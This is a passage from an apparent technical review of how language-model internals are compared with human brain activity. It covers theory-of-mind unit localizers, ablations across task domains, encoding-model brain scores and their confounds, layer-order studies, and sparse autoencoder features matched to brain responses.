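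Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control and far more material in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Evidence suggests that people use overlapping brain regions for both.

The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 stories per condition instead of ten, modelled on four kinds of experiment that had located the theory of mind network in people. They kept only units with a statistically significant difference between conditions, up to 1% of the model's units. As a control, they used the same number of units with the smallest difference in either direction. To check that the selection was stable, they chose units using 90% of the stories and tested them on the remaining 10%, and repeated this for ten rounds. For most of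 the localizers, the units distinguished the two conditions in at least eight rounds.

They then removed the units from 20 models. Five of their six predictions held on average. Removing the theory of mind units lowered scores on theory of mind and on pragmatics, in both cases by more than removing the control units did. It did not reliably lower scores on two general language tests. The sixth prediction, that pragmatics scores would fall more than general language scores, failed. The estimated effect on general language was so uncertain that it could have been as large as the effect on pragmatics.

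The effects are modest. Removing the theory of mind units lowered theory of mind scores by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' regression, only 0.06 more than removing the control units did. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from removing any units at all, and without the control, the researchers would have attributed all of it to the loss of theory of mind units. The figures for pragmatics (0.30 and 0.07) give the same proportion.

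Only three of the eight localizers beat their controls on both abilities. The one built from stories about irony and deceit, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did not. Removing the units also impaired the models' ability to track where objects are. That impairment could plausibly explain the whole result, since a false-belief story usually involves an object that someone moves while someone else is away. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on such tracking, in which case "theory of mind units" would be a misleading name.

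### Forty-six tasks in six models

The most extensive test came from an MIT group that includes Fedorenko. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered four domains that each have their own brain network in people: language (eight tasks), formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (nine) and social reasoning (nine).

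They did not use a localizer. Like Hanna and colleagues, they paired each problem with a minimally different version, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every unit inside the models' feed-forward steps:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient here measures how strongly a unit affects the model's preference for the right answer, so a unit scores high only if it both responds to the change in the problem and influences the answer. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of units, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

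Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. (Agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.)

These figures conflict less with those of Hanna and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. An overlap of 12.9% between two sets of 1,000 units means they share about 230, and for language tasks alone the overlap was 9.9%, or about 180. So most of the important units for one language task are not among the most important for another. Han and colleagues emphasise that tasks share much more within a domain than across domains, while Hanna and colleagues emphasise that even related tasks share little. Both descriptions could be true of the same model. But the brain's language network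 responds to both grammar and word meaning, and neither study found units that general.

Han and colleagues also intervened on the units, because overlap alone doesn't show that they affect the model's performance. They selected the top units for one task. While the model worked on a problem from a second task, they replaced those units' activity with the activity the units would have had on the alternative version of that problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

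This intervention avoids the unnatural states that come from setting units to zero, but it misses any unit that contributes the same amount to both versions of a problem, like the units Yavuz found for questions about capital cities. Low damage outside a domain could therefore mean that the units aren't needed there, or only that they contribute equally to both versions.

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the units set to zero, which would reveal any constant contribution from those units. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

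| Units removed | Swapped, same domain | Swapped, other domains | Zeroed, same domain | Zeroed, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The pattern remains, which is probably the study's best evidence that the units are selective, but the effects are much smaller. Swapped activity pushes the model towards a wrong answer, so the larger effects seen with swapping are partly a measure of that push.

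The result for language also looks like the opposite of what AlKhamissi and colleagues found. Their language units were indispensable for every verbal task, but those found by Han and colleagues hardly affect reasoning. In one example, Han and colleagues set a larger group of language units to zero and asked about a rubber band left in a hot car. The model still got the physics right but made mistakes in grammar. Each study defines "language units" by a different contrast, which probably explains the different results. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which differ in nearly everything that makes text readable, while Han and colleagues used pairs like "key" and "keys", which differ only in number.

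Wording could also explain the groups, because physics problems mention objects and social problems mention people. Han and colleagues found that several measures of similarity between the prompts reproduced the four domains less well than the overlap between units did. Domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for this similarity, but the effect was considerably weaker with the measure that compares whole sentences (0.14) than with the cruder measures (0.38 to 0.47). Seven of the nine physical tasks also use the same prompt format, with two worked examples before the question. Rewriting tasks from all four domains in one format would show how much the format affects the groups.

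The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small, old model that fails at the reasoning tasks. Only the division between language and everything else appeared. They take this as evidence that the finer groups come from the reasoning and not from the materials. GPT-2 is a weak control because it mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a problem, and the scores depend on the difference between them.

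### What a localizer can validate

The brain is more useful in this last study than in the comparisons with stroke patients, because the four groups came from neuroscience and the overlaps were measured in the models, so the two could have disagreed. Some of the agreement is weak evidence, since anyone would expect addition to share units with subtraction. The result for code is more telling. Code was grouped with arithmetic and logic both in brain scans and by the overlaps in the models, although its words and grammar might suggest that it belongs with language. The brain evidence is still incomplete, because Han and colleagues assigned many of their tasks to a brain network by analogy, without scans of people doing them.

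Such a match supports claims about which tasks share units and which depend mostly on different ones, but not about how the units perform those tasks. For example, one model might add numbers digit by digit and another might combine memorised results, yet both could use mostly separate units for arithmetic and grammar. Neither a localizer nor a table of overlaps would distinguish the two models, and the brain's division of labour gives no reason to prefer one explanation of how a model adds over the other.

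Even the modest claim needs more controls than any of the five studies used together:

- **Separate stimuli.** Researchers should choose the units on one set of materials and test them on another, preferably with a different contrast for the same ability.
- **Matched control units.** Random units are too easy to beat. The controls should come from the same layers and have equally large activity, so that outliers cannot explain the difference.
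- **Unselective control units.** These should show no difference between the conditions, as in the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues. Low activity is not enough.
- **More than one kind of ablation.** Setting units to zero can do unrelated harm, and swapping activity between similar inputs can miss a constant contribution. A result should hold under both.
- **Abilities that should survive.** For language units, some of these tests must not depend on reading, which requires a model that also takes images.
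- **A cross-over.** Removing the arithmetic units should harm arithmetic more than beliefs, and removing the theory of mind units should do the reverse. If a single set of units harms both more, the localizer has found something general.
- **A common format.** Tasks from different domains should share their prompt layout and type of answer, and tasks within a domain should vary in both.
- **A rival grouping.** Researchers should state in advance where the brain's grouping departs from one based on common sense or similar wording, and count only those cases as support for the brain as a reference.

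## Predicting human brain activity from language models

A localizer only compares a unit's average activity under two conditions, but most comparisons between language models and brain recordings use more of the data. Researchers give a model and a group of people the same text, then test how well the model's activity predicts the people's brain activity, sentence by sentence or word by word. By 2021, the predictions looked good enough that some neuroscientists took them as evidence that brains and language models process language in similar ways. Researchers have since argued about what else might explain these results.

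### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a model's internal activity for the same stimulus. For one voxel and one layer, it has this form:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the layer's n units for a given sentence. The w values are the regression's own weights, which researchers fit to the brain data while the language model stays unchanged. They usually use ridge regression, which picks the w values that minimise

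sum of (measured − predicted)² + λ × sum of w²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. GPT2-XL, the model at the centre of the dispute, has 1,600 units per layer, while one of the standard experiments uses only 243 sentences. Without a penalty, the regression could fit all 243 responses exactly, including the noise, and then predict responses to new sentences poorly.

Researchers therefore judge the regression by cross-validation. They fit it to part of the data, predict the rest, and repeat this until they have tested it on every part. With functional MRI, they also have to allow for the slow response of blood oxygen. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), for example, gives the regression four copies of the model's activity, delayed by about 2 to 8 seconds.

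Take an invented layer with one unit, four training sentences and three held-out ones.

| Sentence | Unit's activity | Measured response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −3 | |
| Training 2 | −1 | 0 | |
| Training 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Training 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| Held-out 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Held-out 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Held-out 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a single unit, the best weight is the sum of activity × response, divided by the sum of squared activities plus λ. For the training sentences, this is 11 ÷ (10 + λ). If λ is 1, the weight is 1, so the predictions for the held-out sentences are −1, 0 and 1. Their correlation with the measured responses is 0.5.

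Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because brain measurements vary when the same person reads the same sentence again. The noise ceiling is the best correlation possible given that variation. Researchers estimate it from repeated measurements or from how well other people's brains predict the same responses. If the ceiling in this example were 0.8, the brain score would be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. (Some studies report the correlation itself as the brain score.)

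A correlation does not measure the size of the errors. The same three predictions have an R² of 0, because their squared errors add up to 2, the same total as guessing the training average of 0 every time.

### The claim that better language models predict the brain better

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In one, ten people read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. In another, five patients with electrodes on the brain read 52 sentences word by word. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. The researchers used only the voxels and electrodes that a sentence localizer selected.

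GPT2-XL scored best overall, reaching nearly 100% of the noise ceiling for the passages and single sentences, and 32% for the stories. Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), but performance on other language tasks was not linked to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the human language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that GPT2-XL scored about 51% before training, with random weights, and suggested that its architecture alone might make it somewhat brain-like.

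These percentages are relative to the noise ceiling, so the correlations themselves were lower. The ceiling was 0.32 for the passages, so a perfect score means a correlation of about 0.32, or about 10% of the variance in the measured responses. For the stories, the ceiling was 0.20, so a score of 32% means a correlation of about 0.06. The ceiling adjusts only for noise, so a model can still raise its score by tracking sentence length if a voxel reliably responds more to long sentences.

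### Shuffled sentences

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* One of the researchers, Idan Blank, had also worked on the original study. The team's main objection was that Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set.

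Neighbouring sentences produce similar brain activity, partly because they share a topic and partly because the signal changes slowly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of a passage are 3, 4, 4 and 5, compared with an average of 0 over all passages. If only the third sentence is in the test set, a regression can predict the average of the other three, 4, and be exactly right without any information about the words. If the whole passage is in the test set, the regression has no responses from that passage to train on, so it predicts the overall average, 0.

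To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no language. Each sentence has its own unit, which is also partly active for neighbouring sentences in the same passage but not for sentences in other passages. With shuffled data, this baseline predicted the passage responses better than GPT2-XL did. For the stories, its R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

The researchers also calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success the baseline could account for:

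share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of baseline) ÷ R² of GPT2-XL

If GPT2-XL alone explained 4% of the variance, the baseline 3%, and the two together 5%, GPT2-XL would add only 2 points to the baseline. The baseline would then account for the other 2 points, or half of what GPT2-XL explained. In the two passage experiments, the baseline accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

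Shuffling also changed which layers looked most like the brain. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled sentences, but its middle layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. The two rankings were strongly negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76), so anyone who used the shuffled scores to decide which layers resemble the language network would have picked the wrong ones.

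### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Holding out whole passages removes the leak, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation for a good score. Feghhi and colleagues found that two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, accounted for 98.4% and 100% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained. An untrained network carries position information because it adds a position signal to every token. It also carries sentence length, because its first layer turns random inputs into values with a positive average, so their sum over a sentence grows with the number of tokens. The untrained model's good score is therefore not evidence that its architecture is brain-like.

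For the trained model, they added features in order of complexity and calculated the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that each set accounted for.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word meanings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

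A static word meaning is a fixed list of numbers for each word, so "mouse" gets the same list whether it means the animal or the computer device. The percentages are averages over participants. The shares in the second row are about 76% and 87% if calculated from the group's average R² values instead.

Length and position are nuisance variables, but word meanings are part of language, so the results could still reflect a real match between the model and the brain, mostly in information about individual words. They give much less support to the idea that the two combine words in similar ways, and combining words is what distinguishes GPT2-XL from a list of word meanings.

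In the electrode recordings, word position accounted for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explained. Some of that may reflect meaning, because activity rises over the course of a sentence, probably as its meaning builds up. Every sentence had eight words, so the data can't separate a response to position from a response to growing meaning.

The same group extended the critique to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi et al., 2026). They held out whole passages, sentences or stories and found no reliable link between brain scores and next-word prediction among models that process words in context. The link appeared only when they included the two static word models, which predict both brain activity and the next word poorly. Adding GPT2-XL to predictors based on position, word rate and static word meanings improved predictions of brain activity significantly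 in about 3.4% of voxels for the passages and in none of the regions for the stories.

The comparisons also depended on how researchers summarized a model's activity for each sentence. For the passages, models that read only from left to right significantly outperformed models that read in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons when researchers used the activity at the last token, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or added up the activity over the sentence.

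Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that small, noisy datasets put large models at a disadvantage, because a regression with thousands of weights overfits more easily than one with a few. Some of what GPT2-XL shares with the brain may therefore have been undetectable.

### What holds up in larger recordings

The critique applies mainly to the three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one with shuffled data. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed with their criticism of shuffling but warned against dismissing the whole field because of it. He pointed out that studies with about 100 participants, or with five hours of stories per person, had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores.

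Nastase also suspected that the localizer had made things worse, because an encoding model needs voxels whose response varies from one sentence to the next. Voxels that respond strongly to every sentence would give a language model little to predict.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that the brain learns by prediction. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) propose that learning to predict words leads a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. The brain could rely on similar features for reasons other than prediction.

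*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Nastase co-wrote, provides some of the best evidence for a real match between language models and brain activity. Ten epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers compared how well models with 82 million to 70 billion weights predicted the recordings from continuous, held-out stretches of the podcast. Larger models predicted better, up to about 7 billion weights. In one family of models trained on the same text, both the smallest and the largest clearly beat static word meanings and standard speech features. The smallest also beat an untrained copy of itself.

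The researchers had chosen the 160 electrodes by how well static word meanings predicted their activity. That should have favoured the static features, so the language models' advantage over them is probably real. The advantage of larger models is a little less certain, because Hong and colleagues kept the best result for each electrode across all layers and time lags, which gives a model with 80 layers more chances at a high score than one with six.

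Context made less difference in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The study used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and held out one whole scanning run at a time to test predictions. A multilingual version of the language model BERT predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages, but static models, which represent a word the same way in every context, predicted it equally well or better. BERT's last layer explained variance that its own input did not in 46 of 416 regions, and the input explained no additional variance in any region. Processing words in context therefore improved predictions in some regions, but not enough to beat a good static model across the brain.

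Two other studies tested whether the match depends on training with human language. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) found that the match vanished in models trained on proteins. This is a weak control, because a protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids and most English text probably turns into gibberish when encoded with it. Parra also removed the models' position signals, which lowered brain scores by up to 0.4. But position signals averaged over a sentence also reveal its length, so the drop may partly reflect the loss of that information. Parra used 243 sentences from the disputed passage data and did not report whether passages were kept whole.

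Computer code is a fairer comparison than proteins. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared models trained on simple stories with models trained on code. It mostly tested predictions on whole passages or stories held out from fitting, and it averaged results over all layers instead of picking the best one. It concludes that natural language, rather than code, shapes how well models match brain activity.

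The most negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. To pass, a model had to meet four requirements:

- predict brain activity better than scrambled and random versions of its own features
- reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains
- lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a particular mechanism
- come close to how well one set of brain measurements predicts another, as in the proposed NeuroAI Turing Test

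None of the 146 model comparisons passed any of the four tests. But only 35 of 414 predictions correlated positively with the brain data, when about half should do so by chance, so the analysis was probably poorly suited to the models. The only control that passed all four tests was a simulation with an artificial signal, which doesn't show that the method could detect a real match between a language model and brain data.

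Long recordings also have confounds. Hadidi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a position signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and left those seconds out of the test. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write encoding features as readable code with no trained weights. In a set of scans of people listening to stories, the agent found a signal at the edges of each scan that was unrelated to language. An ordinary encoding model can rely on such a signal without anyone noticing, because nobody can read its thousands of weights.

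### Whether layers follow the brain's order

Sounds reach the auditory cortex before other regions work out what a sentence means. If a language model's layers worked in a similar order, early layers should match early stages in the brain, and later layers should match later stages. Such a match would be more useful for interpretability than an overall score because it would give information about particular layers. Three recent studies reach different conclusions about whether this match exists.

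| | Hong and colleagues | Yang, He and colleagues | Raugel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Electrodes in the brain | Functional MRI | Magnetic fields outside the head |
| Listening time per person | 30 minutes | About 95 minutes | 10 hours |
| People | 10 | 112 | 3 |
| Text before each word | As much as the model allows | Only the current sentence | 50 words |
| Evidence of order | Best layer in each region | Best layer in each region | Time at which each layer matches best |
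| Result | Clear in the smallest model, weak in the largest | No consistent order | Very strong |

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli et al., 2025) makes the strongest case that language models and the brain process language in a similar order. The study used magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. For nine layers of each model, it predicted the layer's activations from brain activity, the reverse of an encoding model, and found how long after the start of a word the match was best. Across nine models, the average correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. The correlation rose with model size, from 0.44 in a model with 14 million weights to 0.96 in one with 12 billion. Untrained models showed no such order.

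A correlation of 0.99 reflects only the order and relative spacing of the peaks. Nine layers that matched best at 400, 405, 410 milliseconds and so on would have a perfect correlation, even though they would all match at almost the same time.

The order could also arise because deeper layers contain more information about the next word, which the listener hears a few hundred milliseconds later. Deeper layers would then match later brain activity even if the brain predicted nothing. Raugel and colleagues found the order in both the most and the least predictable words, but this explanation depends on how predictable the following word is, so they could test it by splitting the data by that measure instead.

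The evidence that the order of layers matches the order of brain regions is weaker. Hong and colleagues found that in their smallest model, early layers best predicted the upper temporal lobe and later layers the frontal lobe. In the largest model, most electrodes matched best within the first quarter of the layers, and the expected order reappeared only when they analyzed only electrodes that peaked in the first half of the model. Yang, He and colleagues found that most pairs of layers predicted most regions equally well. Each region's best layer was quite stable within a language, but how stable it was in one language was unrelated to how stable it was in another.

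The results may disagree partly because the models received different amounts of text. When Raugel and colleagues gave a Llama model no context, its correlation fell to 0.19, and most of the improvement from adding context came within the first 50 words. Yang, He and colleagues gave their models only about 15 words on average. They also used functional MRI, which is too slow to separate events a few hundred milliseconds apart. Their result is therefore evidence against a simple map from model layers to brain regions, but only weak evidence against a shared order in time.

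Even if the order were confirmed, it would be modest evidence that language models and the brain share a method. Any system that understands sentences has to identify words before it can combine them, so two quite different systems could go through those stages in the same order.

### What a high score supports

If a layer predicts a brain region's activity well on held-out stories, after controls for length, position and word rate, then some information in the layer is linearly related to that activity. This means that a weighted sum of the layer's units rises and falls with the region's response. Such a result can count against some claims about the model. For example, if a late layer predicted responses to meaning that simpler features could not predict, that would be evidence against the claim that the layer had discarded word meanings.

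A high score, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information it contains. The untrained GPT2-XL contained information about sentence length and scored well, even though it couldn't do anything with language.

A layer's score for predicting a brain region is also weak evidence for an account of that layer if other layers predict the region equally well. Naming errors caused by damaging one layer are weak evidence for the same reason if damaging other layers also causes them. Much of the information about individual words survives from one layer to the next, which may be why so many layers predict the same regions.

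The flexibility of the regression also makes it harder to choose between explanations. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this by simulating human judgements with one of 20 vision models, fitting all 20 to those judgements, and checking which fitted best. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had generated them came first less than 80% of the time. Brain recordings of language offer far fewer data points, and none of the candidate models generated them.

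*Back to the Feature* (2026) objects that a single score doesn't show which parts of a layer's activity produce the match, so some researchers now use sparse autoencoder features as predictors. But knowing which parts match doesn't show whether the model depends on them.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text, then tested them on more than 200 language tasks. They did worse than matched models that had kept their brain-related information, which suggests that this information, or something closely tied to it, helps with language tasks. However, the training changed the whole model and may have removed knowledge of meaning or grammar that researchers could have identified without brain scans.

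A better test of a claim about one layer would be to remove only the part of that layer's activity that predicts the brain region. If the claim is right, this should impair the ability in the claim more than other abilities, and more than removing an equally large part that doesn't predict the region would.

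## Sparse autoencoder features tested against brain responses

Researchers who predict brain activity from sparse autoencoder features instead of raw units hope to learn which information produces the match between model and brain. The comparison is also a kind of test of the autoencoder, because a feature's match with a brain response might be evidence that the feature is a real part of the model.

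### What the training rewards

For a list x of a layer's unit activities, a standard sparse autoencoder computes a list of features f and then a reconstruction x̂. In the notation of Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, these are:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_d

The W terms are grids of weights, the b terms are constant offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Training minimises

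sum of (x − x̂)² + λ × sum of f

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Guo and colleagues used 16,384 features for the 1,600 units in each GPT-2 XL layer, with about 50 features active at a time.

Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty depends on how the rest of the model uses the layer. Suppose a layer represents dogs with two directions at right angles, one for animals in general and one for dogs, each with strength 1. If every feature's direction has length 1, an autoencoder with one feature per direction reconstructs this perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two also reconstructs it perfectly, but its activity is √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder toward the merged feature. A separate "animal" feature may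 then respond to cats and sheep but not to dogs, which researchers call absorption. A larger autoencoder can also split features into narrower ones, so the list of features depends partly on the size the researcher chose.

Theory gives a reason to expect good features to match the brain better than raw units do. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting those features overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives how this overlap lowers standard measures of similarity, even between networks with identical features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), replacing units with autoencoder features typically raised the similarity between toy models, with similar gains between vision networks and brains.

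### Two hundred sentences in a scanner

The most thorough comparison for language is in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026). Eight people each listened to 200 varied sentences three times in a scanner with more than twice the usual field strength. The researchers averaged the three responses to each sentence and kept the left-hemisphere voxels that responded reliably.

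The language model was Gemma-2-2B, and the layer used has 2,304 units. The researchers tried an ordinary autoencoder with about 16,000 features and a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, with about 32,000. The Matryoshka's first 128 features were trained to reconstruct the layer roughly on their own. Four further groups, of 384, 1,536, 6,144 and 24,576 features, each corrected the remaining errors, so the early features carry general information and the later ones add detail.

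Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence. They also gave the regression the sentence's average surprisal, where

surprisal = −log(probability the model gave to the token)

Language regions respond more strongly to sentences that are hard to process, and surprisal is a common measure of that difficulty. If an analysis doesn't control for surprisal, a feature that happens to be active in difficult sentences might seem to predict brain responses because of its content.

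For each voxel, one regression selected a small set of features, 18 on average for the Matryoshka autoencoder, and a second combined them with surprisal to predict responses to held-out sentences. The Matryoshka features predicted about as well as the raw units, and the ordinary features somewhat worse. The regressions also selected about as many raw units as Matryoshka features. The features have the advantage that people can interpret them, but they did not show the gain expected from the superposition argument. These brain data therefore give no reason to think the features are closer than the units to how the model really works.

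Adding features to surprisal significantly improved predictions of brain responses in the temporal regions (p < 0.001) but not in the middle frontal gyrus. In two other datasets, the gain was also smallest in the middle frontal gyrus and largest in the anterior temporal lobe. One dataset came from five people reading 1,000 sentences, and the other from people listening to nine stories. For the stories, the researchers tested predictions on whole stories they had not used for fitting.

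The regressions for the language regions used 828 different features at least once, but a few dominated.

| Feature | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| 79 | Locations and scenes |
| 44 and 71 | The first token |
| 40 | Informal talk about emotions and relationships |
| 94 | Public figures involved in events |
| 389 | Questions about ideas, processes or existence |
| 1916 | Consequences or results of processes |

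Features 79 and 44 were the most common. Feature 44 is active only at the first token, so its average over a sentence depends on how many tokens the sentence has. An activity of 6 at that token averages to 0.6 over 10 tokens and 0.4 over 15. All the sentences had the same number of words, so extra tokens usually came from rare words that the tokenizer had split into pieces. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the feature tracks difficulty that surprisal does not capture.

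The model processes text from left to right, so activity at the first token can't depend on rare words later in the sentence. Feature 44's brain match, one of the most widely shared in the study, comes from averaging over tokens and provides no evidence about what the feature does in the model.

Another result is more favourable to the features. Lepori and colleagues found 32 voxels that shared a profile of ten features, mostly about people, and then looked for that profile in 1,490 other voxels across the left hemisphere. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 voxels that fitted the profile (80%) lay in an area associated with theory of mind. Only 20 of the 86 voxels (23%) that the ten features predicted well but with a different profile lay in that area. The matching voxels could easily have been elsewhere, so this result supports the label "people" for the group of features,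 though not for each one. The participants had not done a theory of mind localizer, so the area's location comes from other people's brains.

The data also provide little evidence about which features belong to a particular voxel. When the researchers repeated the selection for two kinds of voxel on separate halves of the sentences, 11 of the top 15 features were the same. For a single voxel, only 19–24% of the features chosen in either half were chosen in both.

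### Why the broadest features predicted best

The first 128 Matryoshka features predicted responses in the brain's language regions better than the other 30,000-plus combined. Lepori and colleagues take this as evidence of a deeper correspondence between brains and language models, because brain responses could have matched the model's finer details instead.

The researchers acknowledge that the measurements may also favour broad features. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it may blur narrow responses together. Narrow features are also active only in certain sentences, and just 24% of the features in the last group were active in any of the 200 sentences. The researchers checked that each group had a similar number of features (37 to 51) that were active in at least 50 sentences, so the later groups did contain features that could be tested.

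Another disadvantage of a large feature set is that more features can correlate with a voxel's responses by chance. Each regression used 160 training sentences. If the features were pure noise, the strongest chance correlation with a voxel would be roughly 0.2 among the 122 active features of the first group and 0.3 among the nearly 11,000 active features of the others. The larger set could therefore predict less accurately even if it contained the same useful information.

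A fairer comparison would draw many sets of 128 features from the later groups, matched to the first group for how often they are active. It should also include the first 128 principal components of the raw activity, which are the directions along which it varies most. If these predicted brain responses as well as the first group did, the result would reflect broad variation in the model's activity rather than those particular features.

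### Rival descriptions of the same model

Guo and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They used scans of eight people who had each listened to about six hours of stories, and tested their predictions on whole stories that they had not used for fitting. GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT-2 XL into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two annotators checked a sample.

| Predictors | Correlation with brain responses |
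|---|---|
| Raw units | 0.310 |
| All autoencoder features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 |
| Principal components | 0.251 |
| Random features, same total variance | 0.213 |
| Random features, same number | 0.198 |

The raw units predicted brain responses best. The semantic features clearly predicted them better than random features with the same total variance did, so the type of feature matters. But the random features still explained 4.5% of the variation in brain responses (the squared correlation), more than half of the 8.1% that the semantic features explained.

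Guo and colleagues also tested whether the features matched responses in the expected brain regions. Based on earlier neuroscience, they predicted 10 matches among the 25 possible pairs of five brain regions and five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or space. Seven pairs were significant, including six of the predicted 10, an overlap that would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. The count is uncertain because their text lists eight pairs that fit the predictions. Ratings of single words for concreteness, emotion and social content gave only two significant pairs.

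Passing this test is better evidence than a high correlation because the features could have failed. However, the result supports only broad categories that each pool many features. Any decomposition that separates emotional text from spatial text might pass, even if it divided both categories quite differently from how the model does.

### Matching one feature to one voxel

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched features directly to voxels in brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. They trained an autoencoder on every layer of six vision models and, for each voxel, found the single feature whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's response. The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average best match was 0.24, or about 6% of the variance.

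In the image model CLIP, features matched to the brain's face area responded to faces, and features matched to its food area responded to food. In two other models, the last layer had no such features for the body, scene or word areas.

Mao and colleagues calculated the similarity before the ReLU step, when a feature is only a weighted sum of raw units plus a constant and most of its values are nonzero. The match therefore doesn't test sparsity, which is the reason for expecting the features to be meaningful.

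They also report no comparison with raw units or with random weighted sums of units. A 12-layer model of the kind they used has about 147,000 features to search. Even with that many features, pure noise would produce a best match of only about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs, so chance does not explain the matches. But random weighted sums could also match brain responses, because the units themselves respond to the pictures. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell how much the autoencoder contributed.

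### Removing the features that match

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) removed brain-matched features to see what the models lost. They used three models that process video, sound and text, along with brain scans of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. Their autoencoders kept the 32 largest feature values for each token and set the rest to zero.

For each of seven large brain networks, the researchers picked the 24 features that correlated best with the network's activity. Removing duplicates left about 100 features per model. They set these features to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing an equal number of control features, which had middling correlations with the brain and were as similar as possible to the selected features in how active they were.

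| Model | Features removed | Extra loss in brain correlation | Extra loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 98 | 0.0101 | 1.7 points |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 115 | 0.0029 | Near zero |
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 111 | 0.0013 | Near zero |

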